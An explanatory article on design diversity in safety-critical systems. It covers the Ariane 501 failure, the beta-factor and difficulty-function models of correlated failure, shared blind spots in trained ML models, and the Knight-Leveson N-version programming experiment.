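# Design diversity against systematic failures in machine-learning systems

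## Why do identical copies of a system fail together?

Design diversity is the practice of building the redundant parts of a safety-critical system in deliberately different ways, so that they are less likely to share the same mistake. Engineers have used it for decades in aircraft flight controls, railway signalling and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. It also matters for machine-learning systems, because two systems that learn from the same examples tend to get the same things wrong. Plain redundancy, which means having more than one part for the same job, is simpler and works well when parts wear out, but it may do nothing about a mistake that every copy contains.

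The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501 shows how identical copies fail together. On its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, the European launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement and passed the results to the flight computer. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the flight computer could switch to. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

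The fault was in a calculation carried over from Ariane 4 that served no purpose after lift-off. The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in flight than Ariane 4. The value overflowed, the processor raised an error, and the specification required the unit to shut its processor down after any error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern that the flight computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their extreme position.

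The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the guidance processor's mid-flight shutdown on a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Switching to the other unit makes sense if an error means that a chip has broken, but here the hardware in both units was working and the design was wrong. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching the leftover function off after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detects a fault, and testing with realistic trajectories. They did not include a differently built second unit. Removing a shared fault is a good solution, but it requires finding the fault first.

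### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of failure that the Ariane programme treated as one. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure, in the definition reproduced in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Replacing a worn-out unit fixes a random hardware failure but not a systematic one, because the new unit has the same fault.

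A systematic failure needs an earlier mistake and a condition that triggers it. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification* that the mistake can lie undiscovered for a long time, and that the failure then recurs whenever the condition is present. Although this recurrence is not random, the condition can arrive at random, so engineers can speak of the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a system fails on a randomly drawn demand, where a demand is one occasion on which it must give a correct output. Such figures deserve some suspicion. A note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, warns that rates of systematic failure "cannot be accurately statistically quantified" because the events behind them are hard to predict.

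If several units contain the same systematic fault and meet similar triggering conditions, the result is a common-cause failure, meaning the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause. Hardware can fail this way too. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes reactor trip breakers that all had the same weak spring and unlubricated pivots, so none of them would trip on low voltage. But hardware units differ a little in manufacture, surroundings and use, so a shared flaw usually makes them fail at different times, which gives the operators a chance to notice. Identical programs receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same moment, so they run into the same bug together. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant, redundant controllers had a bug that kept them from leaving self-test mode when the plant needed them, and all of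 them were in self-test at once. A test revealed the problem. Wyman and Johnson also observe that very good quality control makes units more alike, and so more likely to share any flaw in the design.

### Votes and the beta factor

A channel is one complete path from input to output that can perform the function alone, and a voter is the component that combines the outputs of several channels into one. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, one working channel is enough, as when either of two channels can shut down a reactor. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, at least two channels must work, and the voter outputs the majority result. The third channel is there mostly to prevent false alarms from stopping the plant. Either channel can cause a false shutdown in a one-out-of-two arrangement, whereas two out of three requires a second channel to agree.

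Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Redundancy is appealing because this chance is so low, but the calculation is wrong if the failures are correlated.

The usual correction is the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits a channel's failure rate into an independent part and a part that comes from shared causes, and defines beta (β) as the shared part divided by the total. The same split works for probabilities per demand. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then for two channels

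P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both channels fail. The second is the probability that they fail separately on the same demand. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and separate failures account for less than 1% of that rate. The table gives the results for other values of β, always with channels that fail once in 1,000 demands.

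| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | One out of two: system failures per million demands | Two out of three: system failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 11 | 13 |
| 10% | 101 | 102 |
| 20% | 201 | 202 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once β reaches 10%, the choice of voting arrangement hardly changes the result, but lowering β from 10% to 1% makes joint failure about nine times rarer.

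The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every channel or none, so it cannot represent a cause that defeats only two channels of three. Users must also choose β. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and Rausand gives the resulting range as 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Field data suggest that these values may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. Results varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain kinds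 of equipment.

All of this concerns physical equipment, and a β of 10% would be wrong for two copies of one program. For a software fault triggered by the input, identical copies with identical inputs have a β of 100%. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which the second and third copies add no protection.

### What two trained models can share

A learned system belongs in that bottom row too, because of how developers make it. In supervised training, they collect examples, such as photographs of railway track, and people label each one with the answer the system should give, such as "person" or "clear". A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and use the share that the model gets wrong to estimate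 how often it will err in use.

Nobody writes the rules that such a model follows, so nobody can read through them for errors. The errors are still systematic. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* points out that trained models are mostly deterministic in use: the same input produces the same mistake, every time and in every copy. Its example is an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99% of the time and consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Put some invented numbers on that. Say one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, and the detector misses all of those and nothing else. Anyone who assumed independence would expect two copies to miss the same person once in 100 million images. In fact they do so once in 10,000, which is to say whenever a wheelchair user is there. (The theory of varying difficulty starts from this bunching of failures on certain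 inputs and extends the point to versions that are not copies.)

A second identical copy still protects against hardware faults such as a burnt-out chip or a loose cable. It may also help a little with learned errors if its input differs slightly. Powell, Arlat and colleagues call this data diversity in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, where a small change to the input can be enough for a program to avoid a failure that only rare values trigger. This might help with a borderline image, but it is hard to see how it would help with a whole category of people that the model never learned to recognise.

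Training a second model separately removes some of the overlap but by no means all of it. Imagine two detectors for the same driverless train, from two teams. In roughly the order in which the work proceeds, a shared cause can get in at these points:

- The task definition. If the brief to both teams asks for people and vehicles on the track, neither detector will learn to stop for a fallen tree. This is the nearest relative of the Ariane failure, where the requirements left out the trajectory.
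- The collected data. Models trained on the same data tend to rely on the same accidental patterns, and *Planning for Mistakes* mentions detectors that take a dog for a wolf because there is snow behind it. Gaps carry over as well: a model may detect adults reliably and miss children who were never in the pictures.
- The labelling rules. The people who label images follow written instructions. If these tell them to skip anyone more than half hidden behind a post, both models learn to ignore half-hidden people, even if each team took its own photographs.
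- Pre-trained weights. Developers often start from a model that somebody else has already trained on a large general collection, and continue the training on their own examples. Two teams that start from the same model may both keep its blind spots.
- The training code. A bug in a common software library, one that crops the edge off every image for example, affects everything that passes through it.
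- Sensors. Both models may depend on one camera, or on two cameras of the same type that the same low sun dazzles.
- Processors. A design flaw in a chip, or in the tools that translate the model for it, can corrupt the output of two otherwise unrelated models.
- The test set. This one puts no error into either model. It lets the same errors through. If the test images contain no wheelchairs, both detectors pass, and both teams report an excellent score.

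The order of the list matters more than its length, because differences further down don't protect against a shared cause near the top. Two models that share such a cause will both drive through the fallen tree, even if they have different architectures and run on different chips.

### Where the idea of diverse channels came from

Powell and colleagues trace the idea of checking one computation against a different one to Dionysius Lardner's 19th-century writing on Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Its modern form dates from the 1970s, when several researchers, including Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, worked out how to tolerate design faults in software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the results. Aircraft makers adopted the principle. Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 runs two differently designed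 programs and isolates its own output if they disagree. The plane has two types of computer for the pitch axis, with different processors and manufacturers, so there are four pitch programs. Wyman and Johnson describe a broader rule adopted by the United States nuclear regulator: where a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or an equivalent one. They report that N-version programming itself was little used in the nuclear field. Maintaining several sets of software was expensive, and it was unclear whether separate teams make different mistakes, a question John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in an experiment in the 1980s. Wyman and Johnson's main objection was that errors in the requirements cause much more trouble than errors in the code, and every version is written from the same requirements.

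## How much can a second, different version help?

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that replacing an identical copy with a different version (another program or model built for the same task) cannot make a one-out-of-two pair worse, provided that nothing goes wrong in combining the outputs. This is because the copy already fails wherever the original does. At best, the new version succeeds wherever the original fails, and the pair never fails. At worst, it fails in all the same places, and the money spent on it is wasted.

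Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that two versions cannot be assumed to fail independently, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated. Multiplying the two failure rates is therefore not a valid way to calculate how often both versions fail together.

### Why separate work does not give separate failures

If a company ran the same development process thousands of times, each time with a new team, nearly all the resulting versions would handle an easy demand, and many would fail on a difficult one. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the share of these versions that fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty function. This thought experiment gives "independent development" an exact meaning, which is that two versions are drawn at random from the collection and the first draw has no influence on the second.

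Demands also arrive at random, some kinds more often than others. Let E stand for the average over demands, weighted by how often each one occurs. The chance that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn demand is then

p = E[θ]

Now take one particular demand x. Each of the two versions fails on it with probability θ(x), and because the draws are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

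P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The term (E[θ])² is p², the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands, and it can't be negative. So the average probability that two independently developed versions fail together is at least p². It equals p² only if all demands that can occur are equally difficult, which is implausible for any real task.

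The rest of this section uses an example in which 1% of demands are hard. Any version has a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. One version therefore fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, or one in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates. The variance in failure probability across demands accounts for 99% of the one-in-10,000 rate.

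The reason is easier to see after one version has already failed. The chance that the other fails on the same demand is

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

In the example this comes to 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.1. A failure of the first version means the demand is hard, and the second version fails on one hard demand in ten, so their failures are correlated even though neither version's developers copied the other's mistakes. This 0.1 plays much the same role as the beta factor does for hardware.

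Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the same effect with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. In software, the probability of failure may range from almost zero on some demands to almost one on others, which can make the gap much larger. Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up case with five demands and four possible programs, in which one program fails on 0.58% of demands and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. The second program removes only about a third of the failures, and multiplying the two programs' failure rates would understate the pair's failure rate by a factor of 110.

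A low failure rate does not protect against this. The versions in the following table all fail once in 1,000 demands and differ only in how concentrated their failures are.

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard demand | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, a second version is no better than a copy. Shared causes push a system towards that row. If the teams' common training images lack a kind of person, images of such people may have a difficulty close to 1 for the whole pile. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives the example of a mistake so natural that 90% of versions contain it. Even with separate development, both versions contain the mistake in 81% of pairs.

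### Making different demands hard

Eckhardt and Lee's calculation covers two teams that follow the same process and differ only by chance. A manager can also insist on differences, for example by giving each team its own programming language or testing method. This is forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover it by giving each method its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, both fail on a given demand x with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over demands gives

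P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance has replaced the variance. It is positive if the demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B as well. It is negative if those demands tend to be easier than usual for B, and the pair then does better than it would if its failures were independent.

If method B in the example also has 1% of hard demands, each with a 0.1 chance of failure, but only half of them are hard for method A too, then 0.5% of demands are hard for both methods. The pair fails on 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005 of demands, or one in 20,000. If the methods share no hard demands, the pair never fails.

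Finding a second method that avoids half of the first's weak spots would be a considerable achievement, yet it only halves the rate of joint failure, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. To reach the one in a million of independent failures, the methods could share only 1% of their hard demands, which is the overlap expected if each method's hard demands were scattered at random. Method B therefore matches independence only if A's hard demands are no harder for B than any others. To do better than independence, B must be unusually good at the demands that A handles badly.

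Still, mixing methods is a good bet. The square of θA − θB can't be negative, and it follows that

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²])

On average, the two versions in a mixed A-B pair fail together no more often than the mean of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two single-method pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. The argument extends to larger systems. With three equally good methods and five channels, only one of which has to work, AABBC is better than AAABC.

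Combining versions from two methods can be worse than using two versions from the better method if the other method is much worse. Suppose method A fails with probability 0.1 on the 1% of demands that are hard for it, and never fails on the rest. Method B fails with probability 0.15 on those hard demands and with probability 0.5 on another 5% of demands. The two methods look very diverse because most of B's failures are on demands that A handles perfectly. But they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.00015 of demands, compared with 0.0001 for two versions from method A. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers about this and about the opposite case, in which two mediocre but very different methods beat the two best ones. In practice, hardly anyone knows enough about the methods to tell which case they are in.

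It is doubtful that forced diversity can make the covariance negative in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for programs from two experiments. It was positive for the programs that Knight and Leveson collected from separate teams, but negative for an experiment in which researchers planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application.

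Littlewood and Strigini describe two extreme views of where difficulty comes from. One is that the faults that survive careful development come from the problem itself, so changing the method changes very little. The other is that difficulty comes from the combination of problem, method and people, so a different method changes which demands are hard. They place the truth in between and offer evidence that presentation matters a lot: picking numbers from one to nine until three of them add up to 15 is mathematically the same game as tic-tac-toe, yet people find tic-tac-toe much easier. Banning pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) rules out pointer errors but makes other parts of the program harder to write. The ban helps the pair of versions only if the new errors affect different demands. No choice of programming language will help a system detect a pedestrian who is invisible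 in thick fog.

### The same mathematics for hardware

R. P. Hughes arrived at almost the same model as Eckhardt and Lee while studying hardware. If one of two identical emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the cause may be freezing weather or poor maintenance, which would make the other pump more likely than usual to fail too. In Hughes's model, the operating environment replaces the demand, and the stress it puts on components replaces difficulty. Unlike a program, a pump can fail today and start tomorrow in the same conditions, but this hardly changes the algebra.

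*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extended Hughes's model to different types of component, as Littlewood and Miller had done for software. Littlewood's example uses invented records of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He sorted the demands into environments, estimated how often each type fails in each environment, and combined the results. The estimated chance of joint failure was 0.0906 for two As, 0.0756 for two Bs and 0.0656 for one of each. The mixed pair had the lowest chance of the three, but it was still more than twice the 0.0288 expected if the failures were independent.

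Littlewood thinks that hardware engineers can use these formulas in practice, because they have records of many components in a modest number of environments. Software engineers have two or three versions and a vast number of possible inputs, so they can't estimate how difficult any input is. Trained models fall in between, because repeating a training run needs computer time but no new team. A developer could train 50 models by one recipe and directly estimate θ for that recipe from the fraction that fail on each test image. This estimate would not show how hard the same images are for a team with different data.

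### Measuring the overlap

For two finished versions, the calculation no longer needs an imaginary pile. Let pA and pB be the shares of demands on which each version fails, and pAB the share on which both fail. Littlewood and colleagues show that the joint rate again equals pA × pB plus a covariance, where the covariance now describes these two versions and nothing else. Three measures of failure correlation follow from it:

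- The double-fault rate is pAB itself.
- The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures is pAB / (pA × pB). It equals 1 if the failures are independent.
- The phi correlation is (pAB − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)). It equals 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two versions fail on exactly the same demands.

The table gives all three for pairs of versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands, with joint failure rates from the worked example.

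| Pair | Double-fault rate | Ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Same method | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.099 |
| Two methods, half the hard demands in common | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 0.049 |
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Two methods, no hard demands in common | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Here, there are a hundred times as many joint failures as independence would produce, yet phi is only 0.099, which looks negligible. Phi's maximum is also lower when one version fails much more often than the other. If version A fails once in 1,000 demands, version B fails once in 100, and B fails whenever A does, phi is only about 0.31, even though adding B to A prevents no failures.

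The ratio depends heavily on how good the versions are. If two versions have the same failure rate p, it can't exceed 1/p, so the maximum is 5 for two weak classifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time. At a ratio of 4, 80% of each classifier's errors coincide with an error of the other, compared with 0.4% for two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

The double-fault rate matters to the user of a one-out-of-two system, but it can fall either because the versions have become more different or because one of them has improved. Debugging shows why it helps to report more than one measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make each version more reliable while leaving the versions less diverse. In the worked example, suppose that testing halves each version's failure rate but removes only failures that the two did not share.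 The ratio rises from 100 to 400, but the double-fault rate remains one in 10,000, so the pair is no more reliable than before.

### When the wrong answers agree

A majority voter is more exposed than a one-out-of-two shutdown system, because matching wrong answers can outvote a right one. Suppose three classifiers are labelling a person on a railway track. If two of them answer "shadow", the voter outputs "shadow" and overrules the correct channel. If one answers "shadow" and another "signpost", no two channels agree. The voter can't identify the right answer, but the disagreement shows that something is wrong, and the train can brake. With five channels and a voter that takes the most common answer, two correct channels beat three wrong ones if the wrong answers all differ.

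The same goes for two channels with a comparator, which detects wrong answers only when they differ. Littlewood and Strigini consider an output with ten possible values, nine of which are wrong on any given demand. If each failing version picked one of the nine at random, two failing versions would agree one time in nine, and the undetected failures in the worked example would drop from one in 10,000 to one in 90,000. But if both versions contained the same mistake, they would probably agree every time. Littlewood and Strigini think this is more realistic, because similar mistakes are the likely reason that versions fail together, as when two models learn from the same mislabelled photographs. They found no justification for the discounts that some assessors apply. If the only possible outputs are "person" and "clear", any two wrong answers on the same demand are identical.

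Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed whenever most of the versions fail, even if their wrong answers differ, because a critical system may have no safe state to fall back on. Even by this count, voting usually helps. In the worked example, a two-out-of-three system built by one method fails on 2.8 demands in 10,000, compared with 10 for a single version. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail on only 0.03 in 10,000. For larger votes, they tried a pattern of difficulty they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no demand on which more than 10% of versions fail. The system then needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

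More voters can also make things worse. If 60% of versions fail on some demand, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues warn that forced diversity can also increase failures in two-out-of-three systems. To illustrate, suppose three rare kinds of demand each make up 0.05% of the total. Versions from method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those from B on kinds 2 and 3, and those from C on kinds 1 and 3. Each version fails once in 1,000 demands, and so does a vote among three copies of it. A vote among A, B and C fails 1.5 times in 1,000, more often than the copies, because two of the three channels are wrong on every one of these kinds. If any single channel were enough to stop the train, a system with the same three versions would never fail.

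### The average pair and the actual pair

Any result calculated from a difficulty function is an average over the versions that developers might have built, and the particular pair they install may be nothing like that average. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin. Two versions that never fail together don't show that the process that produced them reliably produces such pairs, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased.

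In the worked example, it is possible that no pair of versions fails at the average rate. Suppose there are ten kinds of hard demand, each making up 0.1% of all demands, and every version fails on exactly one kind, picked at random. Each kind still has a difficulty of 0.1. In nine pairs out of ten, the two versions fail on different kinds and so never fail together. In the remaining pairs, both versions fail on the same kind, so the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as a single version. The average over all pairs is one in 10,000, as the formula requires.

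Although the second version cut the average failure rate tenfold, developers who knew only the process behind their pair could claim, with 99% confidence, no better than one failure in 1,000 demands. They could have claimed the same for one version alone. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the opposite result, in which a second version only halves the average failure rate but improves the figure that developers can claim with 99% confidence from one failure in 100 demands to one in 1,000. That could happen if all versions share a core of common faults and the worst ones have additional faults that a partner would rarely share.

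The remedy is to test the actual pair, although confirming a very low joint failure rate this way takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues suggest an intermediate step that uses separate tests of the two versions. The tester divides the demands into classes, multiplies the two failure rates within each class, and averages the products, weighting each class by how common it is. In the worked example, separating hard demands from easy ones gives a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. They propose that a regulator treat such a figure as the lowest failure rate the developer may claim, not as an estimate, because demands within a class usually differ in difficulty too. For example, two versions that share the same blind spot would also get one in 10,000 from this calculation, but they would fail together ten times as often.

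## Do separate teams make different mistakes?

Teams that work separately make different mistakes, but they also make some of the same ones, and their programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine. Earlier researchers had found common faults in multi-version programs, but nobody had designed an experiment to test independence statistically.

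### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, to each write the same program. The task came from an aerospace company and was part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after another research group found it ambiguous. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, but let them consult any textbook or mathematician.

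Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed between programs because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong or if the program raised an error, such as by trying to take the square root of a negative number.

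Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). To check that the excess was not luck, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

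where n is the number of inputs, K the number on which two or more programs failed, and P the chance of this happening on one input if failures are independent. Independence would push z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. The result was 100.51. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Any bad habits that students at one university picked up from the same lectures do not explain the result, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. But of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input. A manager who picked two programs blindly could therefore have ended up with a pair that never failed together, or with a second program that prevented none of the first one's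 failures.

Version 22, the worst program, accounted for just over half of all the failures in the experiment, but it came much closer to failing independently of the Virginia programs than the other Irvine programs did as a group. It had 105 joint failures with the Virginia programs, summed over all pairs, compared with about 38 expected by chance, or 2.8 times as many. The other 17 Irvine programs had 1,668, compared with about 21 expected, or 79 times as many. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one bad program, and versions 19 and 24 came at least as close to chance although they rarely failed. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a careless program fails in ways that no other program does, while the failures that remain in better programs tend to come from things that everyone finds difficult. If so, multiplying failure rates is least safe for the careful, well-tested channels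 that people want to use in critical systems.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults and estimated that about half of these involved two or more programs. The faults found in only one program were often simple slips. One student wrote an index *i* where the program needed *j*, and the program failed 1,297 times. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

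The shared faults were more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to a limited precision, so they got some borderline cases wrong. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this fault, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

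Another common fault was in the test for three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result and another only 37 times, because the rest of the code used the faulty test differently. The first program also failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did.

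So a shared misunderstanding may cause hardly any joint failures, or the maximum possible number. This is one reason separate development can help even if both teams get the same thing wrong. Littlewood and Strigini list accidental differences in the effects of similar mistakes among the ways to obtain diverse failures.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults behind the joint failures and found that some of the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors looked quite different but still made the programs fail on the same inputs. The researchers attribute this to inputs that are special cases and cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, if three radar points lay almost on a line, one program might misjudge the angle between them, while another might get the smallest circle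 around them wrong. Comparing the two pieces of code would reveal no common mistake.

Real programs thus show the pattern that the theory of varying difficulty predicts. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not reduce these faults much.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguities or gaps in the shared specification. The students had understood what the program should do but got the geometry or the arithmetic wrong. A shared specification could still cause common faults in other projects. Knight and Leveson used one from which an earlier project had already removed many of the problems, and most projects don't have that advantage.

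### The objections

Several influential supporters of N-version programming rejected the experiment, mainly Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's originators, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

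Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which produced six flight-control programs in six languages. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers, and that the number of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. The straight-line and cosine faults support the second point. Testing and inspection after acceptance also found 11 more faults at UCLA, including another identical pair, so the share of identical faults rose from two in 82 to two in 11. These numbers are very small, but they are what one would expect if testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

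The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing first and that the 200 tests were only an entry check for the experiment. They added that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. More testing might not have changed much. In a study with eight versions of a program, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Testers may well overlook the same special cases as programmers.

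Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. Like Eckhardt and Lee, they counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed. Joseph thought it failed only if the wrong answers matched. Which definition is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each output, as a critic had suggested, and got identical results.

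The length of a specification is weak evidence of how much room it leaves for diversity. Avizienis and Lyu, whose specification at UCLA ran to 64 pages, thought that Knight and Leveson's six-page one left too little. According to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which gave the programmers less freedom. Both tasks were small by industrial standards.

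The use of students is a better objection, although it applies to all the university experiments. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear that they would make more varied ones. One Irvine participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, but faults in that participant's program caused failures that correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

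The most persuasive answer is a replication in which a group led by David Eckhardt at NASA tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group's development process was close to the one at UCLA, and Kelly himself was a member. However, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still describes reliability and fault correlation as "a debatable topic".

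Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one problem. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless, and their data show a considerable benefit from them. People on both sides sometimes overstate what they claimed.

### Can three flawed versions beat one good one?

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that correlated failures weaken the case for building several versions, but that developers who can afford to do so still should, because the combined system will probably be more reliable than any single version they could have built instead.

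Knight and Leveson published enough counts to test part of this. The table gives averages over every combination of their 27 programs. A majority vote counts as failed if most of its programs fail. The column for independent failures uses each program's own failure rate.

| System | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 | none |
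| Three versions, majority vote | 37 | 1.1 | 19 times |
| Five versions, majority vote | 9.6 | 0.002 | 73 times |
| Two versions, one correct is enough | 13 | 0.36 | 54 times |

On average, a three-version system failed 19 times less often than a single program, but it would have been more than 600 times better if the versions had failed independently. Hatton asks whether spending the money for two extra teams on one program could have made it 19 times more reliable. That would be hard to achieve through better testing or a more careful process.

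His argument also assumes that the advantage of voting keeps growing as single versions improve, though more slowly than it would if failures were independent. The figures that Knight and Leveson collected from three experiments don't fit that assumption very well. In an early UCLA experiment by Kelly, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and three-version systems on 20%, a 1.4-fold improvement. In the NASA experiment, the rates were 0.6% and 0.02%, about a 30-fold improvement. Knight and Leveson's programs were the most reliable, but their improvement was 19-fold. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and Kelly may have chosen unusually difficult inputs. Still, the advantage could easily shrink as programs improve, for instance if testing mainly removes failures that the programs don't share.

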